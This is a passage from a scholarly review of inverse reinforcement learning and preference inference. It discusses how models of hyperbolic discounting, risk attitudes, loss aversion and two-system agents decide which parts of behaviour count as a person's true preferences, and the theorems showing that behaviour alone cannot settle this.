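Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that formal models of addictive substances let past consumption change future utility, both with and without the substance. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker +1, while going without gives her −5 because of withdrawal. Softmax choice depends only on the difference, 6, so a model that fixes the utility of going without at 0 will give the cigarette +6, as if she greatly enjoyed it. After a year without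 cigarettes, the withdrawal is over and the difference has fallen to 1, but the model will still predict that she misses them as much as before.

Spite may look like a taste for something else. A man who dislikes donuts might buy the last one whenever he sees his rival behind him in the queue. If the modeller records only the food, the man seems to like donuts on some days and not on others. If the modeller also records what the rival gets to eat, U will give a positive value to the rival going without, and this preference will have the same status in the model as a liking for noodles.

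### Conflicting treatments of risk

Researchers disagree about whether attitudes to risk are preferences or errors, and U can express only some of these attitudes, such as the caution of someone who cares less about each further dollar she gains. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Ellsberg whose results are harder for U to express. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red pays $10, which suggests they think fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red. But they also prefer the first urn when black pays $10, which suggests they think more than half are red.

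No utilities for winning and losing can explain both choices. In the best softmax fit, the person believes exactly half the balls are red and picks an urn at random. Even if someone chose the known urn a hundred times in a row, the best fit would still be random choice, unless the modeller let U include a value for drawing from that urn.

Even when U can express a person's attitude to risk, it may distort that attitude. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by Rabin showing that slight caution over moderate sums, if it comes from the utility of money alone, implies extreme caution over large ones. For example, someone who always turned down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was, would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. A researcher who attributes the first refusal to U will infer an extreme caution over large sums that she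 may not have.

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), avoid this by giving risk its own component. They use costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed. Their agent considers a set P of possible probabilities and judges each action by its worst expected cost:

risk of an action = max over p in P of E_p[cost]

Suppose a driver follows another car. If she stays close, she loses 100 units of utility if the leader brakes and nothing otherwise. If she falls back, she loses 5 either way. If P contains only the true probability of braking, say 0.025, the expected loss from staying close is 2.5, so she stays close. If P also includes a probability of 0.3, the worst expected loss from staying close is 30, so she falls back.

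Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving game. The leader chose a new manoeuvre at random every two seconds, and participants had to follow closely without overtaking. They inferred each driver's costs from how she drove after the leader chose, when nothing was uncertain, and then inferred P from how she drove just before the choice. One participant fell back before every new manoeuvre, while another stayed close throughout. The method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, by up to about 30 per cent, but for one driver its error was twice as large.

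They call what they infer "risk preferences" and want robots to be able to mimic them. But a driver with no special dislike of risk who believed the leader would brake with probability 0.3 would behave exactly like the cautious driver in the example. Participants did not know the true probabilities and had only a minute of practice to learn them. Under the 2016 standard, this driver's caution would count as the result of a false belief, and the researcher would remove it. A robot that imitated her would fall back, while one that combined her costs with the true probabilities would stay close and might well frighten her.

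*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) criticizes a method based on the same class of risk measures because that method "does not differentiate between the reward and the decision-making model". The paper's own method learns the value function that produces the person's attitude to risk. This function looks like a preference and captures more of her caution, but the researcher still has to decide whether to respect that caution.

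Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put loss aversion on the other side of the line. In their simulations, a loss-averse person replaces each reward r with

log(1 + r) for gains, and −c × log(1 + |r|) for losses

where c sets how much more heavily losses count. With c = 2, an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8 is worth 0.5 × 2.40 − 0.5 × 2 × 2.20 = −1.0 to her, so she refuses it, although it would gain her 1 on average. Chan and colleagues call a person irrational if her way of planning brings a lower expected reward than the best plan for at least one possible reward function. They therefore count the refusal as a failure to get what she wants. But they also note that her behaviour is the same as that of an optimal planner whose rewards are the transformed ones. A modeller could put the transformed rewards into U and conclude that she was right to refuse.

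Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, build a similar value function into the training of language models. They start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In its standard form, the value of an outcome z is

(z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

where z₀ is the reference point and the two numbers are medians across people. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe these perceptions as "biased", yet they train the model to produce outputs that score well on a function of this kind. They replace the powers with an S-shaped curve that makes training more stable. They leave out the theory's distorted probabilities because people do not see how likely a language model is to produce each possible output.

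The paper's default setting weights desirable and undesirable outputs equally, so it does not include loss aversion. After correcting for the number of examples of each, the paper recommends weighting desirable outputs equally or up to one and a half times as heavily. Weighting them more heavily is the opposite of loss aversion. These features were chosen because they improved performance. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered the score on one set of reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1. This is good evidence that the curve helps training, but it does not show that people would want their biases preserved.

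| Work | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | U, with any attitude to risk that U can express | discounting, false beliefs and noise |
| Majumdar and colleagues | costs and attitude to risk | leftover prediction errors, including those due to false beliefs about the leader's speeds |
| Chan and colleagues | the reward before any transformation | loss aversion and insensitivity to scale, along with biases such as optimism and hyperbolic discounting |
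| Ethayarajh and colleagues | a reference point and a curved value function, with loss aversion as an option | distorted probabilities |

These works disagree partly because they have different purposes. A robot that shares a road with people has to predict their caution whether or not it is reasonable. But that purpose does not settle what a loss-averse person wants. She can defend refusing a gamble if losing would really hurt her more than winning would please her, or if she will face it only once and could not afford the loss. Her position is weaker if she refuses a long series of small favourable gambles and ends up poorer than she wished.

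Her position is also weaker if her choice depends on the reference point. She ends up with $60 whether she receives $60 or receives $100 and then has to return $40. If she would keep the $60 in the first case but gamble to avoid the "loss" in the second, she is responding to the description, much as the yoghurt buyer does. A researcher could therefore respect her caution and treat the effect of the description as error, but a single parameter for loss aversion doesn't separate the two.

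### Two systems and one person

Some models divide the person instead. A fast, impulsive system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2 each have their own rewards, and the researcher has to choose whose rewards count. In Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and the kale is worth 0 and 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 takes effort, which costs ψ times what system 1 gives up:

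value of a = r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where a* is the option that system 1 likes best. The donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the dieter takes the donut if ψ is above 2. For a snack tomorrow, each system discounts its rewards by its own factor. With the factors that Peysakhovich uses later, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter chooses the donut only if ψ is above 3.3. At ψ = 3, she will eat a donut today and commit herself to kale for tomorrow.

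Peysakhovich then simulated agents of this kind on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. Those that started near the donut ate it, so standard IRL inferred that they liked donuts, even though it had 50 paths and the true discount rates. A designer who relied on this result would give such an agent a donut rather than nothing. System 2 would prefer nothing, worth 0, to the donut, worth −1, but system 1 would prefer the donut, so the inference is wrong only if system 2's rewards are the person's. Peysakhovich states this assumption. He sees it as an advantage over hyperbolic discounting, where a researcher has to decide which date's self to favour, but the researcher now has to decide which system to favour.

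A single system could also produce this behaviour. In a single choice, ψ × r₁(a*) is the same for both options, so the dieter acts exactly like one person who maximises r₂ + ψ × r₁. We could say that she wants to keep to her diet and also likes sugar.

Another problem is whether to count the effort of resisting temptation. At ψ = 3, resisting the donut leaves the dieter with 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the −1 she gets from eating it. A researcher who looks only at r₂ would urge her to resist, while one who also counts the effort would let her eat it. They could agree on removing the donut before she sees it, since she would then get 1 from the kale and have nothing to resist.

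Kleinberg and colleagues use two systems to explain why people keep scrolling when they would rather stop. A user sees a series of posts or videos, each worth v on average to system 2 until it has had enough. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. System 1 is drawn straight to the next item with probability p, whether or not system 2 has had enough. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The expected session length and system 2's expected utility are

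length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 3 and W = 1, a user with q = 0.9 and p = 0 sees 10 items on average and gains 20. A second user, with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, also sees 10 items on average, but she wanted only five of them and gains 5. A platform that knows only the average session length cannot tell these users apart. If it raises p for the second user until her sessions average 15 items, her utility falls to zero, and any further increase makes her stop using the platform.

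This is a mathematical result, not a finding about real users. It shows that a platform that measures benefit by time spent could harm people while sincerely trying to please them. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that appeals to system 1 are always bad, because content that grabs attention can also be more valuable to system 2. They compare a host who refills the salad bowl, which guests may welcome, with one who refills the crisps.

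They acknowledge that the user could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's as her "actual" ones. System 1's enjoyment therefore counts only if system 2 values it too. If someone laughs at silly videos for an hour and later thinks she should have read a book, the model may count most of the hour as a loss. The best defence of this choice is that system 2 can consider both the laughter and the lost hour, while system 1 responds only to the next video.

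That defence does not show that deliberation always represents the person better. Peysakhovich mentions research on cooperation in which system 1 learns cooperative habits and system 2 maximises its own reward. If the researcher applied the same rule there, a man who helps a stranger without thinking would count as making a mistake, and his true preference would be the selfish one he might have reached by calculating. Many people would judge the reverse. The researcher therefore can't use the label "system 2" to decide which rewards are the man's own, and needs a reason that fits the particular conflict.

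### Adapted, manipulated and malicious preferences

The main reason to respect whatever remains in U is restraint in judging other people's tastes. Disliking kale gives a researcher no grounds for treating someone else's liking for it as an error. Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, defended a version of this restraint in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her, although he allowed corrections for false beliefs and careless reasoning. Restraint especially protects people with unusual tastes, because others may find it easier to explain those tastes as a bias than to understand them.

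However, restraint is less convincing when circumstances have limited what a person could want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a woman grows up where nobody lets girls study, and she comes to feel no wish to. If she later turns down a college place, the model will infer that she places little value on education. Her choice may be consistent and well informed, in which case a biased agent model has no deviation to correct. Yet we may doubt that her preference shows what is good for her, because she would probably have wanted to study if she had been allowed to.

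Doubt about adapted preferences is easy to overuse. People sensibly learn to enjoy what they can have, and someone who becomes disabled may value her life highly while outsiders assume she is making the best of a bad situation. A researcher who discounted every adapted preference would have few left, since everyone's tastes depend on what was available to them. Doubt is more justified when someone else unfairly restricted the options, but the utility function U doesn't record how a preference arose.

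Manipulation adds a conflict of interest. If a platform shows someone gossip until she develops a taste for it, IRL will infer that taste from her behaviour, and the platform can then claim to be giving her what she wants. Kleinberg and colleagues do not cover this case because the users in their model never change, but they name adaptation, such as habit formation, as a subject for future work. A modeller who added it would still have to decide whether the user's earlier or later tastes should count.

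Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and spite from those a utilitarian should help to satisfy. He reasoned that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. This does not imply that the man in the donut queue is mistaken about what he wants. He may have thought carefully about his rival and still want him to go without. If a researcher deletes the spite from U as an error, the model will misrepresent the man and fail to predict his next purchase. An assistant that keeps the spite in U can predict the purchase and still refuse to help him make it.

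## Whether behaviour can show which deviations are errors

The man in the donut queue would buy the same donuts whether a researcher called his spite a preference or an error. We need to separate two things a researcher may not know before asking whether behaviour can ever show which it is.

A researcher may not know which model produced the behaviour. The smoker may discount hyperbolically, or she may simply like smoking and skip a day now and then by chance. More observation can help, because someone who simply likes smoking has no reason to pay for a course to help her stop.

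A researcher may also know the model but not which part of it is the preference. This is the position of the two researchers who disagree about whether the smoker's discounting is part of what she wants. They accept the same model, so nothing she does can prove either of them wrong.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. All her rationality, biases and limits belong to the planner. If π is her policy, meaning what she does in every possible situation, then a pair fits her when

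p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π completely, so watching the agent for longer cannot help. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof lets p be the planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always produces π.

Suppose a woman has two possible actions, to smoke or to refrain. She smokes when she is alone and refrains when her daughter visits. Three simple pairs fit her perfectly:

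| Account of her | Her reward function | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for smoking when alone and for refraining in front of her daughter, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | smokes when alone and refrains otherwise, whatever the rewards |
| Anti-rational | −1 for smoking when alone and for refraining in front of her daughter, 0 otherwise | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

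If she is fully rational, she never makes a mistake; if she is anti-rational, everything she does is a mistake; and if she is indifferent, nothing she does matters to her. Her behaviour also fits the more familiar account, in which she wants to quit but gives in when nobody is watching, but no better than it fits the others.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, contrasts it with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for predicting. For an assistant to the smoker, the choice of account matters, because the assistant would fetch her cigarettes under one account and hide them under another. It has no safe compromise either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least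 half as much as it possibly could.

### Why simpler explanations do not exclude them

The accounts in the table look contrived, and a scientist would normally hope to rule them out by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then argue as follows.

In any pair that fits the woman, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A programmer who has the policy can build each pair in the table by adding a few lines. In the pair that treats her as fully rational, the reward function is "1 if this is what she does, 0 otherwise", and the planner only has to search for the action with the highest reward. The pairs in the table are therefore almost as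 short as any fitting pair can be.

A further problem is that if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the reward function −R paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour from −R as p does from R. The second description is barely longer than the first. So even the right account of the smoker has a rival of about the same simplicity, in which she hates everything she loves in the right account and plans to get as much of it as possible.

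Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the accounts in the table. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A reasonable account has to specify how large this error is and why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records only what people pay, so the account must add this information. The argument is plausible but informal, because nobody has written down a reasonable account whose length could be measured. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

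Measuring simplicity by program length has a weakness, because the length depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for the right account of the smoker, that account would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they don't sharply define "reasonable". This gap is little help in finding the right account, because a researcher would have to know that account already to choose a language that favours it.

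Other measures of simplicity do no better. A researcher could penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude a reward of 0 for everything, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude a planner that just takes the highest reward. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three accounts in the table. But a researcher could then describe the woman as indifferent in some situations and fully rational in the rest, and adjust the split until the planner and reward function met that requirement.

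### What each way out assumes

In practice, researchers avoid the theorem by excluding most planners from consideration, and they usually assume softmax noise. But if the reward function can take any form, behaviour cannot refute this assumption, because for any policy that gives every action some probability, there is a reward function that would make a softmax agent follow it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes this point and adds that when the person does not plan this way, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be hers, as with the smoker who wants to quit.

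Evans and colleagues allow a short list of planners instead. Within that list, behaviour can provide evidence about preferences, as when the three lunches raised the probability of a café preference to 0.59. They assume that a restaurant's utilities stay the same from one lunch to the next, and that people depart from optimal choice only in the listed ways. Further lunches could count against either of these assumptions, but not against their third assumption, that only U is the preference.

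*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still learning to get what she wants. In one version, her behaviour converges to a softmax policy. In another, her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that an observer can recover the reward function in some of these settings and that no method can in others. Both versions assume that her early departures from her later behaviour are errors. This assumption is reasonable for someone learning a new game, but a woman who has smoked for twenty years has had plenty of time to learn, so her smoking would be interpreted as what she wants.

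*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks in which the person's reward is already known. This avoids having to list biases in advance, but someone has to label the rewards in the training tasks, and those labels determine what counts as error. If the labeller says that smokers want health, the system will learn to treat smoking as a mistake, but if the labeller says that they want cigarettes, it will learn from the same behaviour that smoking is not a mistake.

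Some researchers would instead explain biases as the best use of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's goals would then be roughly the same as what evolution selected for, and they are sure this is false.

Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. If she calls, she may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. The call fits both goals, though they are opposites. They write a short program for each version of Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and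 calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read her program would know which goal she had.

That works only if the reader knows what the variables in the program stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Even a perfect reading would mainly show which model produced the behaviour. Suppose a scan revealed that the smoker's brain really does divide each future reward by 1 + kd. The scan would confirm that she discounts hyperbolically, and the two researchers would go on disagreeing about whether the division is part of what she wants. (We could also watch Alice when she knows what cards Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would normally tell us what she wants, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people plan.)

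They call these additions normative assumptions, and compare the need for them with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes.

### Unlimited data from a known discounter

Suppose a researcher knows that the woman at lunch discounts hyperbolically, knows k and the amount of noise, and has decided that U alone is the woman's preference. Skalse and Abate show that even with these disputed points settled, the researcher may be unable to work out which lunch the woman would choose without discounting, however much data is available.

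Recall the woman standing at the doors of two adjacent restaurants with k = 1. Rewards on arrival count in full, and rewards one step later count for half. The last row of the table gives the café a different pair of utilities:

| | On arrival | One step later | Value at the door | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | +10 | −6 | 7 | 4 |
| Café | +2 | +8 | 6 | 10 |
| Café, other utilities | +9 | −6 | 6 | 3 |

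The second pair of utilities adds 7 to the café's utility on arrival and subtracts 14 one step later, which cancels out at her discount rate but not at any other. At the door, the café is therefore worth 6 to her with either pair, so she chooses the donut equally often, and observing a thousand lunches would not change the odds between the two pairs. Without discounting, the donut is worth 4, and the café is worth 10 with the first pair but 3 with the second.

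An environment is episodic if every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every such environment, for any reward function there is another that produces identical behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but has a different best policy under another discount function. Almost the only condition on the environment is that the person's action must affect where she goes next at some point. The two discount functions must also give different weights to a reward one step away. A hyperbolic discounter gives it a weight of 1/(1 + k), and an agent that does not discount gives it 1, so the theorem covers every k above zero. It holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents.

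This theorem does not apply to a planner with a cutoff, because she gives full weight to a reward one step away, as an agent without discounting does. A weaker theorem does apply, and it establishes that the problem arises in some environments. For example, if a person makes her only choice at the start and looks three steps ahead, the utilities of everything after the third step have no effect on what she does, so her behaviour is consistent with any values for them.

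The steady discounting of ordinary IRL leaves reward functions ambiguous too. Softmax choice depends only on the differences between the values of the available actions, so behaviour can't reveal an amount added to all of them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, for a known environment and discount rate, behaviour fixes the reward function only up to an adjustment that depends on the situation. Researchers usually regard these adjustments as harmless because they leave the best policy unchanged as long as the discount rate stays the same, but inferring undiscounted preferences requires changing that rate. The 2016 model fits the behaviour with one value of k and then sets k to zero to infer what the person wants, so the ambiguity can make that inference wrong.

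How much harm it does depends on two limits of the theorem. First, the theorem concerns a single fixed environment, and observing the person elsewhere can remove an ambiguity. At the start of her walk, the café is worth 1.29 to the woman with the original utilities and 9/7 − 6/8 = 0.54 with the other pair. The donut is worth 1.00, so she sets out for the café with the original utilities and for the donut with the other pair. Second, some further reward function will also fit the walk, but it may have to assign utilities to particular stretches of road.

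The other limit is that Skalse and Abate let the reward function assign any number to any step. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two fixed utilities on every map, which excludes most of the alternatives. The theorem therefore doesn't refute their results, but the results depend on this restriction. Such a restriction can be wrong, as it was when the smoker in withdrawal was assigned a fixed utility for going without cigarettes.

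*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the corresponding ambiguity about an agent's model of the world. It examines which actions remain possible in new circumstances when behaviour only partly reveals that model.

### Present bias in economic data

Economists who estimate models of choice over time have known about this problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes behaviour as the result of a discount factor, a reward function and a set of beliefs, and explains that an observer cannot recover all three from behaviour without further restrictions. Sometimes the reward is obvious. For example, a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and knowing this makes it easier to infer the player's beliefs. Economists may also assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

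Present bias makes this harder because it adds another unknown. In the earlier exercise example, a woman with β = 0.5 valued exercising today at −2 and exercising tomorrow at 1. A woman with no present bias (β = 1) who faces the same effort of −6 but a benefit of only 4 also values exercising today at 4 − 6 = −2. An economist can learn from their choices about today how much each woman values the discounted benefit, but not whether she cares little about her health or gives extra weight to the present.

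The economist can separate the two women by asking about tomorrow, if she assumes that effort is the same every day and that people expect it to be. The present-biased woman will sign up to exercise tomorrow, while the other still values it at −2 and will not. Without that assumption, the woman without present bias might be tired today and expect the effort tomorrow to be only 3. She would then value exercising tomorrow at 4 − 3 = 1 and sign up too. Fang and Wang (2015) and Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), who study how to identify present bias in data of this kind, also need restrictions beyond the choices.

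If the restrictions are right, the economist learns which model produced the behaviour, including the value of β. Using the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1 when judging what is good for the woman, is a separate decision that the data do not determine. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, similarly warns that two methods can produce the same policy even though reward, noise and unobserved constraints mean different things in each.

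### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues imagine a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A researcher who explains this by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. A researcher can adjust the network to fit known rewards, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards to fit the behaviour.

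Both algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because a person who minimises the reverse of some rewards would behave exactly like one who maximises those rewards, and both would plan consistently. The first algorithm also assumes that the researcher knows the rewards in some tasks. It uses those tasks to learn a model of how the person plans, then uses the model to infer the rewards in the other tasks. The second algorithm also assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the model, a neural network, to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the model and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

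Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with 7 rewarded squares. The agents were optimal, naive or sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without softmax noise. Each method received 8,000 policies, and the algorithm with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the other 1,000. The score was the reward an optimal planner would obtain using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

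| Method | Score, average of all agents | Score, naive discounter | Actions predicted, naive discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal agent | 67.0 | 86.4 | 60.1 |
| Assumes softmax noise | 79.7 | 74.4 | 59.4 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 91.1 | 58.6 |
| Starts near optimal, then learns both | 86.4 | 87.5 | 61.8 |
| Learns both, without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 71.1 |

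Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the method that best predicted the naive discounter's actions recovered almost nothing of the agent's real rewards, so a researcher who chose between these methods by how well they predict would have picked the worst one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, because without an assumption linking the planner to the rewards, the network can fit the behaviour with rewards that have little to do with the real ones.

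Learning also helped only in some cases. For optimal agents, an exact planner scored 98.1, while the two learning algorithms scored 86.9 and 88.5 because the network plans only approximately. For naive discounters without noise, an exact planner that ignored discounting scored 96.1, higher than both learning algorithms. For noisy naive discounters, it scored only 47.7, against 98.5 for the algorithm with known rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest that an algorithm can often score well just by finding the best square on the grid.

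The experiment could compare methods only because Shah and colleagues wrote the rewards first and then added the discounting to the planner. A researcher studying people doesn't know their rewards in advance. She can learn the planner from tasks where people are told what to aim for, such as games. But she then has to assume that people plan what to eat and whether to smoke in the same way as they plan moves in a game, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

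### What a right or wrong bias model changes

Chan and colleagues measured how much reward inference depends on the bias model by simulating people whose rewards and biases they knew. They used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the inference method the correct model of each person. Every type of bias except their version of loss aversion had at least one strength at which, with enough data, the method inferred rewards better from the biased person than from a rational one.

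In one driving simulation, a driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and she has one of four levels of concern for her speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars at every level, so her driving reveals almost nothing about how much she cares about speed. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead merge if they care little about speed, but go off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

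| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true answer), so lower is better. Guessing among four equally likely answers would score ln 4 = 1.386, and the method does barely better than that for the driver who plans seven steps ahead. A second method, which estimated all the driver's weights at once, gave a similar result. The similarity between its estimate and the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, was 0.999 when the driver planned three steps ahead and 0.350 when the driver planned seven.

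These gains require the correct model. When Chan and colleagues assumed softmax noise for people who were biased in other ways, the inferred rewards were sometimes worse than if the researcher had kept her initial probabilities. The damage was greater than any difference between two correctly modelled biases. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further off. A researcher using the softmax model would infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

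A researcher may not need to know exactly which model produced the behaviour. With the right type of bias but the wrong strength, inference was in many cases still much better than with softmax noise. It also helped to assume a steep discount rate for someone who in fact looked only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. However, these two kinds of short-sightedness imply different things about the person, as the friend's reminder about the café showed.

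Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations because measuring accuracy with real people would have required knowing what those people wanted. Any way of finding out, including asking them, would have relied on assumptions about their biases, and the experiment would not have shown whether those assumptions were wrong.

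## Whether human judgment or an inner rational agent can justify the division

Chan and colleagues used simulated people, but in their 2016 paper Evans and colleagues showed human observers the same walks to lunch that they had given their model, and asked them to interpret the walker's behaviour. Behaviour alone cannot show which deviations are errors, but a model that agrees with ordinary human judgment might still seem well founded.

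### How observers explained the lunches

In the first of three experiments, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's and Beth's paths. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had evidence from two earlier lunches that she preferred the café. They scored four explanations from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues had picked these explanations from the ones people wrote most often in a pilot study.

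People therefore readily think of temptation when they already know what someone usually wants. The experiment does not show that people who see a walk end with a donut would infer that the walker prefers the café.

In the second experiment, 40 people explained Beth's path without any background information, and another 31 explained Alice's. One person suggested that the walker did not know about the nearer donut shop, and another that he might like the further one better. Plain preferences and false beliefs both ranked above temptation here. For each path, the model's three most likely explanations, out of four, matched the participants'. A guess would match one time in four, since it only has to pick the same least likely explanation. Whether getting a donut looks like a lapse therefore depends heavily on what the observer knew beforehand.

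In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches that the model had interpreted, two at a donut shop and one at the café after the long walk. When asked which place the person preferred, 54 per cent (±7 points) chose the café. Evans and colleagues compare this result with their model's probability of 59 per cent.

Even with that margin, the result is compatible with an even split. The margin also looks too small. If each person gave one answer, the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval gives

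1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent.

The two percentages also measure different things. The model's 59 per cent is one observer's degree of confidence, while the 54 per cent is a share of people. If all 50 participants had been 59 per cent confident in the café and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have named the café. The actual split suggests that they disagreed, or that many were close to guessing.

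Evans and colleagues report little support for the idea that people infer preferences by counting choices, yet 46 per cent of participants gave the answer that counting would give. The experiments show that many people who had not been told about hyperbolic discounting can disregard the count and explain a choice by temptation. The model therefore captures one ordinary way of understanding other people, which is what Baker and colleagues originally intended inverse planning to do.

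To conclude from the observers' answers that the walker really wants the café, Evans and colleagues assume that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. They do not regard this as a permanent solution, and they call developing other standards a priority for future work.

### Observers who approve of the café

There is particular reason to doubt observers here because their judgments about who a person really is seem to depend on their own moral values. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers more readily saw a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Observers with different moral values also disagreed about which behaviour expressed the true self.

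One of their stories concerns a man who believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. The general pattern held whether the behaviour came from a belief or from a feeling, so observers were not simply favouring reflection over impulse.

These studies asked about true selves, not preferences, so they do not directly show that the 2016 participants made the same mistake. But the lunch scenarios would have allowed it, because the vegetarian café is always the place the walker plans to reach and the donut shop is always the temptation. An observer who thinks people should eat well has a reason to conclude that the walker wants the café, whatever route she takes.

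A researcher could test whether the restaurants' names influence human judgments by swapping them. The model represents each restaurant only by its location and its two unknown utilities, so it would now assign a probability of 0.59 to a preference for donuts. If the human answers fell well below 54 per cent, the names would be influencing them. That influence might still be reasonable, since most people know that donuts are more tempting than salads. A better test would use a steakhouse and a vegetarian café, and compare observers who eat meat with observers who object to it. If each group thought the walker really wanted the restaurant that the group approved of, agreement with human judgment would be a poor standard for deciding what counts as error.

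### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Economists have a similar procedure, sometimes called preference purification, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and mistakes come from bad information, miscalculation and failures to carry out decisions, all of which are faults in the shell. They argue that psychology offers no evidence of such an agent.

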